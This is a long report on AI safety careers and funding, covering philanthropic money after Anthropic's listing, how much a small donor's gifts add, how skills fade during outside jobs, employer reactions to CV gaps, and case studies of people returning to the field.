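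Most of the growth comes from people who were already giving. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had long been in the field, and that AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors.

Governments and companies pay for work outside these totals. The UK AI Security Institute runs a pooled fund of more than £27 million for alignment research, with money from charities and AI companies. Two US agencies offer university teams about $1.5 million each for research on subjects such as interpretability and control. NVIDIA has committed computing power that it values at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. AI companies also employ their own safety researchers.

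### Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November could eventually produce far more money than all of these funders give now, but very little of it is available yet. The table follows the breakdown in Canelakes (2026), *'Voluntary, revocable'*. Share values in the table are based on prices between $83, the listing price, and $95.

| Source | Value | Position in late November 2026 |
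|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity | $112 billion | Not legally binding; they can't sell most of their shares for up to a year |
| Shares pledged by employees | About $23 billion | Most employees have to wait up to 180 days to sell |
| Anthropic's match for those pledges | About $53 billion | Depends on the employees' pledges |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $74 billion | Anthropic has contributed the shares but announced no timetable for grants |
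| Donation to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards | $40 million | Already given |

The stock market filing describes the co-founders' pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the co-founders have not decided when to give or to whom. The pledges' value also depends on the share price. In October, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued them at about $32 billion less, using the latest private valuation.

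None of the four large sums is reserved for AI safety. Anthropic's other commitments so far include $50 million for San Francisco Bay Area nonprofits, $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs and $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits. Employees may also leave donated shares for years in donor-advised funds, which have no annual payout requirement.

Estimates of how much AI wealth will go to charity rest mostly on assumptions. One widely quoted forecast is about $40 billion a year for all causes, if the new donors spend a tenth of their assets annually. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that he had basically no idea how much of that money would come through Coefficient.

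The AI safety field has made plans that depended on a new donor's fortune before. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. The fund closed that November along with FTX, and many recipients of later grants had to return the money.

### The case that extra money adds little

Coefficient's staff can't assess enough proposals to spend the money it already has. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, expects a new AI grantmaker there to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, Muehlhauser writes, the money that person would have directed usually stays in an account for another year. A donor who adds $50,000 to the field's total may only be adding to this unspent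 money.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate of 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide. If they direct all $1.85 billion, each handles $31 million to $62 million this year on average. In September, Coefficient Giving still named staff time as its main constraint.

Some of these sources have an interest in the conclusion. Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, was advertising jobs there. Coefficient is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours, which reports the same shortage. But other major funders told 80,000 Hours the same thing. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports a similar point about philanthropy in general from Kumar Garg, who runs a nonprofit that matches donors with scientific projects.

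Money also cannot quickly relieve the shortage of senior researchers. It can pay for computing power and higher salaries, but Coefficient already encourages its strongest grantees to budget for both.

Ryan Kidd of MATS told Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that it is "not at all easy" to find things worth funding that Coefficient hasn't funded. He said that even funders who set out to fill the gaps Coefficient leaves struggle to find any. Kidd sees many projects, but mostly from Berkeley and through a programme that Coefficient supports, so he could miss projects far from that network.

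### How can good projects still lack money?

In the same interview, Kidd said that many things that should get funding don't, and that the cause is not necessarily a lack of money. A researcher can impress funders with a strong paper and a reference from someone they trust, but people who want to start an organisation have no such standard path.

The blogger Scott Alexander raised the same puzzle in a comment on Muehlhauser's post, naming five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million. If Coefficient had money to spare, why did they still have room for more? Muehlhauser gave four possible reasons:

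- The organisation wants to rely less on Coefficient, and money from elsewhere is scarcer.
- The extra work would do some good, but less than Coefficient expects from its other grants.
- The organisation has found new uses for money since its last grant, and Coefficient can't reassess every grantee every few months.
- The organisation is waiting for Coefficient to consider a renewal or a larger grant.

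The effect of a private donation depends on the case. It may be worth more than its face value to an organisation seeking independence. If the work falls below Coefficient's standard, the donation funds additional but less valuable work. In the last two cases, it may only bring forward money that Coefficient would have given a few months later.

Small projects also take too long to assess for the sum involved. A grantmaker who directs $30 million in 1,800 working hours handles about $16,700 an hour. At that rate, a $50,000 proposal warrants three hours, barely enough to read it and speak to two referees. A sensible grantmaker will often spend the time on a $5 million proposal instead. The average grant listed by Coefficient's main AI fund has risen from $1.7 million in 2025 to $3.2 million so far in 2026, although late entries could change these averages.

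This year one donor, Anton Makiievskyi, put $1 million into a new programme called grantmaking.ai, which funded 33 of 581 applications, with an average grant of $30,303. Reviewers endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from the round. Funding those 58 at the average grant would have taken about $1.8 million more, roughly a thousandth of what funders expect to give this year. Some of them may have found money since. The round closed only in July, so it is too early to judge what the 33 funded projects will achieve.

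Projects can also go unfunded when a fund has more money than it planned for. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026 recommended $63 million, more than double the top of its estimate. Even so, its administrators did not advance some applications that the fund's own evaluators had recommended. The administrators' chief executive admitted that the process had caused confusion and delay.

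The Long-Term Future Fund, whose typical grant was about $25,000, gave $5–6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed this August. BlueDot has since filled much of the gap. By November it had made 1,181 rapid grants averaging about $3,000, and 95 grants averaging about $59,000 to people moving into AI safety or biosecurity. It decides on rapid grants in five days on average. Someone who needs $3,000 for computing time can now apply to BlueDot before looking for a private donor.

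### What a small donor can do

*We need unhobbled donors* (2026), by someone who works on AI safety communications and policy, makes the fullest case for individual giving. It recommends giving soon, before the new AI fortunes arrive, and starting projects that large funders can later expand. Coefficient also recommends giving soon, because organisations need time to hire and plan. For a hypothetical project with $200,000 this year and $2 million next year, a $50,000 gift would add 25% to the budget now but only 2.5% next year.

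Speed used to be a clearer advantage for private donors than it is now. The post reports that good projects often wait three to six months for a decision, but Coefficient recently approved $10 million for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. Other funders are slower. Lightcone Commons planned a two-month gap between closing its first round and making recommendations, during which a private donor could support a researcher. A delay can also end a project. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who left a major AI company to start an organisation with Coefficient's money. Both had other offers, and Brewer thinks Coefficient would probably have lost both researchers if it had decided more slowly.

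Political work is harder for large funders to support. In the United States, most AI safety money goes to 501(c)(3) charities, which can do only limited lobbying. Groups known as 501(c)(4)s can lobby freely, but donors can't deduct gifts to them from their taxable income. For someone who saves 30% in tax on charitable gifts, giving $50,000 to a lobbying group costs as much as giving about $71,400 to a charity. The lobbying group therefore has to do about 43% more good per dollar to be the better choice.

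Each donor can give a candidate's campaign at most $7,000 directly, whether they are a billionaire or a software engineer, so the number of donors matters. But rich people can still spend without limit through outside groups. Foreign citizens without permanent residence can't donate at all. The midterm elections are over, so the post's most urgent example no longer applies.

Some projects could damage a funder's reputation. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that Coefficient avoids whole groups of projects because of constraints on its position. According to the "unhobbled donors" post, cautious funders neglect public campaigns and groups that represent workers or religious communities. But the caution is sometimes justified. Grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted some past grants, including support for advocacy that provoked a political backlash. A private donor has less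 reputation to lose from such a campaign, but a backlash would still hurt other people working on AI policy.

Independent funding matters most for organisations that test or criticise AI companies. According to the post, METR, which evaluates AI models, can't take money from the OpenAI Foundation, but gifts from unconnected individuals don't cause this problem. One donor can't do much to reduce an organisation's reliance on a large funder, though. Suppose an organisation spends $2 million a year and gets 80% of it from one funder. Reducing that share to 60% would take $400,000 from other people, or eight donors giving $50,000 each. Money from another fund may not make the organisation more independent either, because Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient, also partly funds two other funders in the table.

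### Are former trainees better at choosing?

A grantmaker has to judge whether a project would matter if it succeeded and whether the applicants can do it. A former trainee may know from experience whether they can. Someone who shared an office with an applicant for ten weeks has seen how they handle a failed experiment, while a funder would have to ask references about that.

Professional grantmakers don't always have much more experience. Muehlhauser says that Coefficient's generalist posts often suit people straight out of university, although a commenter noted that all four examples had been to Harvard or Oxford. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports doubts about governance grantmakers who have done little advocacy themselves. One grantmaker replied that advocates learn less from experience than people assume, because they rarely find out which of their actions worked. If so, a short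 policy placement doesn't give a former trainee much advantage either.

Former trainees also have weaknesses as donors. They may favour friends, and they see only a handful of proposals, while a professional grantmaker can receive 500 from one call for applications. Their knowledge of the field also becomes more dated each year. Nobody seems to have tested whether their donations achieve more than other people's, so their advantage is plausible but unproven. It is most likely to exist when they fund subjects they have worked on and people whose work they have seen. For anything else, they could give through one of Manifund's regrantors, who choose projects on donors' behalf.

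Someone who turns out to be good at choosing projects might do more as a professional grantmaker. A new Coefficient grantmaker who directs $30 million in a year moves as much money as 600 donors giving $50,000 each.

### Where $50,000 a year goes

Suppose a former trainee, now a senior software engineer, can donate $50,000 a year. The details of both gifts are invented, except where a real organisation is named.

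In the first year, the money goes to an established research organisation that spends $35 million a year, similar to Redwood Research's latest support from Coefficient of more than $70 million over two years. The $50,000 gift covers about half a day's spending. Without it, the organisation would have employed the same researchers, run the same experiments and ended the year with $50,000 less in reserve. Coefficient might respond to the gift by giving $50,000 less at the next renewal, but its staff may not have time to assess another project to fund with that money.

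If f is 0.1 and a researcher costs $200,000 a year, the gift adds 0.025 researcher-years, or about six working days. It would probably add a similar amount at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that announced its 2025 commitments in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

In the second year, the donor gives the money to a researcher they met during a fellowship. The researcher wants to spend six months checking whether published safety tests for AI agents give the same results when someone else repeats them. BlueDot and one other funder have said no, and a third won't decide until spring. Without the $50,000, the researcher will take a software job in January and the tests will probably go unchecked. The donor thinks there is a 30% chance that another funder would pay for the work, so f is 0.7.

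The gift pays for 0.5 researcher-years, 0.35 of which would not have happened otherwise. If the small project's work is half as valuable as the established organisation's, the gift adds the equivalent of 0.175 researcher-years there, seven times as much as the first gift. The two gifts would add the same amount if the small project's work were only about 7% as valuable.

The two refusals should still worry the donor. 80,000 Hours warns of adverse selection, meaning that other funders rejected many of the unfunded projects for good reasons. If there is a 50% chance that the checks will be useless, the gift's expected value falls to about 0.09 researcher-years, still well above the first gift's. It would fall below zero if careless work were likely to discredit sound tests. The donor can ask the researcher to share the funders' reasons, then pay a specialist for a day to read the plan.

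The researcher would also depend on one person's salary, so it is fairer to agree at the start that the money covers only six months. If the first results are good, the researcher can use them to apply to a larger fund, and the donor can look for another project. If every other funder still says no after seeing the results, the donor needs a strong reason to pay for another six months.

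## Do skills stay current enough for a later return?

A trainee who leaves for a technical job can probably come back after a year or two without starting again. Programming skills usually improve in such a job, and mathematical skills last fairly well. Knowledge of current AI models goes out of date within months, and a reference counts for less as the work it describes gets older. No study has followed the skills of people who left AI safety, so these judgements are inferences from research on other workers and from what safety employers want.

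### What an outside job keeps up

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what computations happen inside an AI model, is a good test case because it needs several kinds of skill. Nanda and Smith list linear algebra first among the core skills in their guide for people entering the area, though they think most people greatly overestimate how much they need to know. Linear algebra will be the same in five years, but people forget mathematics they don't use. A quantitative researcher uses linear algebra most days, while a developer who builds payment pages may never need it.

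General programming skill improves in almost any serious engineering job, including one at a trading firm. New developers learn to navigate and test other people's code and to fix urgent failures. A teacher or policy consultant would lose some of this skill unless they programmed in their spare time.

Whether skills in machine-learning engineering (training models and running experiments on them) stay current depends much more on the job. Someone who fits models to market data will keep practising how to handle large datasets and spot faulty experiments, but those models may be small and quite unlike a language model. Many software developers now use language models every day, but only by sending text to a provider and getting text back. An interpretability researcher has to look at the numbers inside the model, and few ordinary jobs offer practice at that.

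Working in software or finance does little to keep someone up to date on safety research. An engineer who uses AI coding tools will have a good idea of what the latest models can do, but won't learn which interpretability methods have failed since leaving the field.

Research judgement covers choosing a promising question, keeping the project to a sensible size and knowing when to drop it. The hiring managers MATS interviewed call this research taste. Quantitative research develops part of it, since most trading ideas fail and a good researcher learns to distrust results that look too neat. But the work gives no practice in judging which safety questions matter, so that part is likely to fade.

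Keeping contacts takes effort. In MATS's 2024 survey, 63% of alumni had met a research collaborator through the programme and 54% a mentor or adviser, while 15% had made no connections of the kinds listed. One alumnus had been discussing research with their mentor for almost two years. Another said that requests to comment on drafts had helped them "stay near the frontier of alignment research". Most respondents were still in the field, where such requests arise in the course of work, but an engineer at a trading firm would probably have to offer to read drafts.

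References have a similar problem, because three years after a fellowship a mentor may remember that someone was pleasant to work with but little about their research. Some of the hiring managers wanted mentors to write a structured evaluation of each fellow, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. A trainee who expects to leave could ask for one before the fellowship ends.

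### How fast do unused skills fade?

The meta-analysis *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combines 1,344 measurements from 457 reports on how well people performed a skill after a period without using it. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed after about 13 months.

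These figures don't apply directly to a trainee. The skills all involved physical movement, while debugging a neural network is a different kind of task, and mental skills may fade faster than physical ones. The monthly rates are also a poor guide to long gaps. If accuracy kept falling at the same pace, all the gains would be gone after 13 months, so the rates can't be used to estimate the loss after five years.

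The bigger difference is that the meta-analysis measures the effect of not using skills, whereas someone with an engineering job uses many of the same skills every day. Its results apply best to skills the job doesn't use, such as examining a language model's internal workings. Occasional practice may slow the loss of even those skills, since the meta-analysis lists it as one possible reason some skills fade more slowly than others.

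Relearning a skill also tends to be quicker than learning it the first time. According to the meta-analysis, researchers should separate what people have retained from what they relearn during the test. For a returning trainee, though, the speed of relearning is what matters. Someone who is fluent again after three days has lost very little, even if the first hour goes badly.

### How fast do technical skills go out of date?

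A skill can also lose value while its owner still has it. Deming and Noray (2020) measured this in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, using 22.7 million US job ads from 2007 and 2019. They counted a skill as new if it appeared in at least 1,000 ads in 2019 and had either been absent in 2007 or become 20 times more common. They compared similar jobs advertised by the same employer in the same area.

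By 2019, 47% of advertisements for computing and mathematical jobs listed at least one new skill, compared with 29% for all jobs. About 16% of the computing and mathematical advertisements in 2007 listed a skill that had become obsolete by 2019, such as Adobe Flash, once a common tool for web animation. Specific software accounted for about a third of the change in required skills across all occupations. Technical jobs that called for 12 or more years of experience required new skills as often as entry-level ones.

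Deming and Noray explain the effect on pay with a simple model. In year *t* of a career, a worker earns

w × (H + (t − 1)a) × (1 − Δ)^(t − 1)

Here w is the wage rate in that career, H is what the worker learned in education, a is what they learn each year on the job, and Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. The middle term grows as the worker learns, and the last term shrinks as old knowledge loses value.

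The same model gives a rough estimate of how much knowledge stays useful during a gap. When the trainee stops learning about a subject, a is zero and only the last term changes. If 5% of tasks are new each year, 90% of the knowledge is still useful after two years and 77% after five. If 30% are new, the figures are 49% and 17%. Both rates are invented, but 5% might suit general programming and 30% might suit knowledge of current AI research.

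The data stop in 2019, before language models became common at work, so they may understate how quickly computing skills change now. They also describe what employers ask for, not how hard the new skills are to learn. Deming and Noray mention research which found that after Apple announced it would drop support for Flash, demand for Flash programmers collapsed, but their wages did not suffer because they quickly learned other tools. They were still working as programmers, much like a trainee who has gone into software.

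### A faster-moving subject

AI changes faster than most technical fields. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, extended the measurements to far longer tasks and to more open-ended ones. Before this update, the horizon had doubled about every four months, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

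If the time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow almost threefold during a six-month absence and 64-fold in two years. But the trend could easily slow. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of around seven months for 2019 to 2025, which would mean less than twofold growth in six months and about elevenfold growth in two years. Extrapolating either rate to five years would not be useful.

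The horizons' growth rate is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that real work is messier than METR's tasks. Naam estimates that METR's results imply horizons, at an 80% success rate, 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. If Naam is right, a returning researcher may find that daily work has changed less than METR's results suggest.

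Even people who follow AI full time find it hard to keep up. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, published forecasts for 2026 in mid-January. By early March, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). A new model, released only two and a half months after the previous leader, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, up from 5.

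Some of what a trainee learned about tools can become worthless at this speed. A fellow in 2025 might have spent weeks finding instructions that got a model through an hour-long programming task, which today's models can do without such help. Observations about where a particular model goes wrong go out of date about as quickly, and research code written for an old model may not run on a new one.

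Progress in AI also makes catching up quicker. While a returning trainee is at work, an AI agent can install the software, explain unfamiliar code and produce a first version of a published experiment. The trainee can then spend the evening checking whether the experiment tests what the paper says it does. Someone who can't do that check may end up with a replication that is wrong even though its code runs without errors.

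Other applicants have the same tools, so catching up faster doesn't by itself make anyone more competitive, but it probably favours people with good judgement. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Research judgement therefore seems more likely to stay useful over the long term than skill with any current tool, though models may improve at judgement too.

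### Do employers mind a gap?

Researchers study this by sending invented CVs to real employers and counting how many invite the applicant to an interview. The results conflict. In an experiment described in J-PAL's *Dependence Duration and Labor Market Conditions*, economists sent 12,054 CVs to 3,040 US vacancies in 2011 and 2012. The callback rate was about 7% for applicants unemployed for one month and 4% for those unemployed for eight. Unemployment beyond eight months made no further difference.

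In *Whom Do Employers Want?* (2018), Farber, Herbst and colleagues found no such decline over the first 24 weeks of unemployment. Only applicants unemployed for a full year got fewer callbacks (9.1%, compared with 11.6% at 24 weeks). In a British trial with 9,022 vacancies, the Behavioural Insights Team (2021) found no significant difference between applicants with a gap of two and a half years and applicants with none. Explaining the gap as childcare didn't help.

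All three experiments concern people without a job, but a trainee who becomes an engineer has no such gap. The closest evidence for them comes from Sweden, where *Do Employers Use Unemployment as a Sorting Criterion When Hiring?* (Eriksson and Rooth, 2014) found that employers disliked applicants who had been unemployed for the past nine months or more, but ignored earlier long spells of unemployment if the applicant had worked since. This gives a trainee whose savings are running low a reason to take a job before their search reaches nine months.

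Applicants who already have a job can be slightly less likely to get a callback. Farber and colleagues found a callback rate of 12.6% for unemployed applicants, compared with 10.8% for those in a job of similar quality to the vacancy and 10.2% for those in a lower-level job. The difference appeared only for the more skilled office jobs. The researchers suggest that employers expect people with jobs to be harder or more expensive to recruit. A safety nonprofit may well think this about someone on a trading firm's salary, so the applicant would be sensible to say early what pay they would accept.

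The British trial also tested replacing employment dates on CVs with the number of years in each job, which raised callbacks by 4.8 percentage points, or about 15%, according to the Behavioural Insights Team. A returning trainee could try this, but employers will soon find out that their last safety project was in 2021.

None of these experiments involved AI safety employers, and the American ones mainly used clerical, customer service, sales and administrative jobs. Because safety organisations rely heavily on references, they probably care less about the dates on a CV than about whether someone they trust has seen the applicant's recent work.

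### Does outside work make a stronger candidate?

Safety employers want people who need little supervision, and a few years in a good engineering team may prepare people for that better than a string of short fellowships. The interviews by MATS support this for some jobs. Putting safety methods into an AI company's products takes senior software skills that people usually develop over years in industry. Hiring managers also said that many candidates lack practice working with large codebases and coordinating work across teams. Employees at big software companies and trading firms do both routinely.

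AI tools strengthen the case for working as an engineer before returning to safety. According to the same interviews, experienced engineers get much more out of coding agents because they notice badly designed code and send it back, while junior engineers often accept it. A trainee who spends three years reviewing other people's code would probably be more useful to a safety team than one who spends those years applying for grants.

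One MATS alumnus made a similar point in the programme's 2024 survey. Asked whether MATS had done any harm, they said they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their machine-learning job, where the technical problems were harder, while the work at MATS was faster and at a higher level. They explicitly limited the comparison to engineering skill, excluding research. Another alumnus thought that MATS had taken time away from programming practice, but that without it they would have spent about as much time on theoretical research later.

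Of the alumni who had got past a first interview, 49% said MATS had improved their research or technical skills in ways that helped. An outside job can't replace a mentor who has watched someone choose a research question. Hiring managers told MATS that even three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. An engineer who can run a trading system without help may still need weekly guidance on which experiment to do next.

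Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, told 80,000 Hours that someone in a small, fast-growing area can become one of its most experienced people extremely quickly. Someone who leaves early can therefore fall further behind those who stay than the number of years away suggests. But new areas keep opening, and in a subfield that is one year old, a returning trainee is at most one year behind.

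Outside work is therefore likely to make someone a better candidate for an engineering post on a safety team, especially if they have been responsible for an important system or managed others. It helps much less for a post that involves choosing research directions, unless they have kept doing some research. The hiring managers also expected judgement and the ability to direct AI systems to become more important, which favours good engineers who have kept up with the research.

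### Returning after six months, two years or five years

A hypothetical trainee finished an interpretability fellowship with one workshop paper and joined a trading firm as an engineer. The job involves writing fast, reliable code but not working with language models. The trainee has about eight hours a week for safety work. The table gives estimates of what they would need to do before applying again.

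| Task | After six months | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read recent papers and try current models | 20 hours | 40 hours | 60 hours |
| Take a course on the wider field | Not needed | 30 hours | 30 hours |
| Relearn machine-learning engineering | Not needed | 80 hours | 240 hours |
| Replicate one recent result | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Do a project with a mentor | Not needed | 130 hours | 130 hours |
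| Total | 60 hours | 320 hours | 500 hours |
| Time needed at eight hours a week | About 8 weeks | 40 weeks | About 63 weeks |

The 30-hour figure is the length of BlueDot Impact's technical AI safety course, which takes five hours a week for six weeks or five hours a day for six days. The 240-hour figure is the minimum that an earlier ARENA course aimed to provide. The other figures are guesses and could be far off for someone with a good memory or a badly chosen project.

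After six months, the trainee's mathematics and research skills should be mostly intact. Their mentor still remembers them, and the workshop paper is recent. They need to find out which of their old assumptions no longer hold. A good way to do this is to repeat the central experiment of a recent interpretability paper on a newer model whose weights are public, then publish the code with a short account of how the results differed. They should first check their employment contract, because some firms restrict outside projects or claim rights over code that employees write at home.

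After two years, the trainee is a much better programmer but out of practice with models. The mentored project is the largest item because it provides a fresh reference as well as practice. SPAR is one option, and its projects can be done remotely. The personal web page *Programs Directory* lists the commitment as about 5 to 40 hours a week. The table assumes ten hours a week for 13 weeks, slightly more than the trainee's usual eight.

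Returning after five years is closer to entering the field for the first time, although with a strong engineering record. The methods in the old workshop paper may have fallen out of use, and the mentor may have changed jobs twice. It would make sense to do the engineering part in one block. ARENA's latest course ran in person from 5 October to 6 November 2026, with an optional first week on the basics of neural networks. If the trainee could take five weeks of leave for a course like that, the other 260 hours would take about 33 weeks of evenings and weekends. They could also apply for engineering posts straight away and learn more of the research on the job.

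Keeping up throughout the absence can take more time than catching up at the end. Two hours of reading a week would take 208 hours over two years, while the reading, course and engineering practice in the two-year column take 150. Much of what the trainee read in the first year would also be out of date by the second. Steady reading is therefore worth it mainly for someone who enjoys it or wants to be ready for an unexpected vacancy.

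Regular contact with researchers is a better use of limited time because it is much harder to rebuild quickly. A reading group is an easy way to get it. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) runs for eight weeks with no work outside the weekly meetings, and it had a virtual version in the summer. One replication a year would take about 40 hours, add some practice, and give the trainee a reason to ask a former mentor about the results.

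## Who has come back to AI safety, and what made it possible?

Very few people have published an account of leaving AI safety for an unrelated career and later returning to a paid job in the field. Two cases clearly fit. One person came back as a web engineer and the other in operations, so neither case shows that a researcher can leave for years and get another research job. A third person returned to research as an unpaid hobby, and it is unclear whether two other careers count as returns.

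Other people have probably come back too. A retention figure for a single day doesn't distinguish people who came back from people who never left, and someone who returns by taking a new job has little reason to write about it.

### Hiring since 2022

Ryan Kidd of MATS told Haimes that in the summer of 2022 everyone in AI safety seemed to be getting their projects funded, with much of the money coming from FTX, and that people flocked to the San Francisco Bay Area. But "very few people got jobs", and Kidd now thinks they came about two years too soon. FTX collapsed that November. MATS had never taken FTX money, and Kidd considers it one of the few training and community projects from that period to have survived.

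Hiring and funding then grew, though the evidence is better for funding. In *New roles on my team*, a 2023 recruitment post, Open Philanthropy's head of technical AI safety estimated that the organization had recommended about $25 million in technical safety grants the year before, and thought more staff could readily double that. The organization, now called Coefficient Giving, committed about 14 times the $25 million in 2025, though that total also covers security and fieldbuilding.

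The British government became an employer in the field in 2023, when it set up what is now the AI Security Institute. The institute also funds researchers elsewhere. Its pooled fund for alignment research started in July 2025 with just over £15 million and has since announced its first 60 grants.

Headcounts of the AI safety field are incomplete. Kairos and Constellation estimate that the field has a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles in 2026. The 2025 estimate was far lower, at about 1,100 full-time-equivalent jobs, but the two probably count different things. At Kidd's growth rate, the number of researchers would have more than doubled since 2022. AI companies rarely publish the size of their safety teams, so it is hard to say how much of the growth happened there.

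A trainee who left in 2022 would find many more jobs today, but also many more applicants. MATS had five participants in its pilot and now has more than 527 alumni.

### Two returns to paid work

Robert describes the clearest case in *My thoughts on direct work and joining LessWrong*. In late 2013, after university, Robert got an internship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment. Robert mainly wanted something for a CV, and achieved little beyond reworking the system that mailed copies of a Harry Potter fan novel to people such as maths olympiad winners.

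Robert then worked as a software engineer in Los Angeles, outside AI, and donated a small percentage of income to MIRI. In February 2022, Robert asked on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss alignment research, which alignment organisations were hiring remotely. Several people replied, but Robert didn't apply to any of the organisations they suggested.

On 1 April Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, published a very bleak post about humanity's chances of surviving advanced AI. Robert discussed leaving Los Angeles with family that weekend, and on 3 April wrote to a member of the LessWrong team. Calls, an office visit, technical interviews and an on-site work trial followed. On 5 July, about eight years after the internship, Robert started at Lightcone, which runs LessWrong.

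Some people would not count web engineering for a forum as AI safety work. Robert argues that a better forum helps alignment researchers write up and discuss their ideas. In the same post, Robert says that most people who want to help should work on alignment directly.

The other case is rmoehn, the independent researcher who left in March 2020 when the grants ran out. On the EA Forum, Richard Möhn now gives the job title "operations associate at Ashgro". Ashgro handles accounting, grant management and staff administration for AI safety projects, and lets them receive donations through its own charity. This counts as a return because running the field's organisations is part of the field, though the work differs from the research Möhn left.

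In between, Möhn found a software job they described as high-impact but unrelated to existential risk. They later said in a comment that the employer was closely related to the makers of two mental health apps. The profile gives no start date for the Ashgro job, so the length of the gap is unclear.

Möhn never entirely left, either. According to the timeline in *I'm leaving AI alignment*, Möhn coordinated applications for the fifth AI Safety Camp from October 2020 to January 2021, starting seven months after quitting research.

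### Three doubtful cases

A commenter on *I'm leaving AI alignment* had followed early mailing lists on existential risk since the late 1990s, and decided around 2004 or 2005 that they weren't cut out for alignment research. They started a PhD, but dropped out in 2011 because they needed a better-paid job, and became a software engineer. Being good at the work gave them confidence. For several years they thought their best contribution might be to earn money and fund other people, but in 2017, after a 12-year gap, they noticed they had ideas of their own to offer. They have done alignment research in their spare time since then, but have never held a safety job.

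Andrew Critch, a mathematician, is a better-known possible case of someone returning to AI safety. Critch co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality in Berkeley, moved to New York in April 2014 to trade stocks, and came back in September 2015 to become a research fellow at MIRI. The centre taught people to reason better and did not do AI safety research, so MIRI may have been Critch's first safety job.

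Alex Altair may also have returned. Dovetail's *Contributors* describes Altair as a former MIRI fellow and MATS scholar who now leads Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents. The biography gives no dates and mentions no outside job, so Altair may never have left the field.

| Person | First involvement | Outside job | Gap | Role on return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert | MIRI internship, late 2013 | Software engineer | About 8 years | Engineer at Lightcone |
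| Möhn | Alignment research, 2016–2020 | Software | Unclear | Operations associate at Ashgro |
| Commenter | Mailing lists, until 2004–05 | Software engineer, after a PhD attempt | About 12 years | Unpaid research |
| Critch | Rationality training, 2012–14 | Stock trader | About 17 months | Research fellow at MIRI |
| Altair | MIRI fellowship | None mentioned | Unclear | Leads Dovetail |

### People who came from outside

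Stories of people who moved into AI safety from another career are much easier to find, but most of those people had never worked in the field. *Switching to AI Safety* (Irpan, 2024) describes Irpan's move to Google DeepMind's safety team after eight years in robotics. Irpan had made friends in effective altruism between about 2015 and 2018 but saw it as a movement to support from outside. Another person worked for more than a decade as a product manager on finance software and became a research manager at MATS in January 2025, after planning the change for several years around a full-time job and a family.

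An engineer who had been earning to give at the recruiting company Triplebyte quit in 2017. They studied machine learning and conducted technical interviews for MIRI as a volunteer. They then did a month's trial at OpenAI, which told them to learn more machine learning and reapply. They accepted a job at MIRI instead.

These cases show that employers will hire people from software and finance. They are weaker evidence about returning, because a former trainee may have to explain why they left. Kaufman's move from Google to pandemic detection is even less relevant, since pandemic detection is a different cause. The 72 people in Clay's data who took a further fellowship aren't evidence of returns, as most of them may never have left.

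Former trainees have one advantage over newcomers. In a 2026 interview study of 18 professionals who were trying to enter AI safety, 13 called it the most complicated career change they had made. They had worked for an average of 15 years in fields such as technology, law, policy and communications. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Nine of the candidates didn't know which signals employers were looking for.

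The researchers also interviewed seven people on the hiring side. Five described screening questions that tested familiarity with the community, such as which events and programmes an applicant had attended. A former fellow can answer these questions, at least for the years before they left. But the advantage may be modest, since one organisation received 670 applications for a single job.

Most of the 18 had responded to an earlier article by the same researchers, which probably attracted people who were frustrated with the process. The study also didn't separate those who had found a job from those still looking. Its results are therefore a good guide to what can go wrong but can't show how often people succeed.

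### Did more jobs bring people back?

Alarm about AI triggered Robert's return. In February 2022, Robert knew of organisations that were hiring and applied to none. In April, Robert contacted Lightcone. The job market can't have changed much in between, but the problem had come to feel more urgent, which made Robert more willing to move. By Kidd's account, very few newcomers to the Bay Area got jobs that summer.

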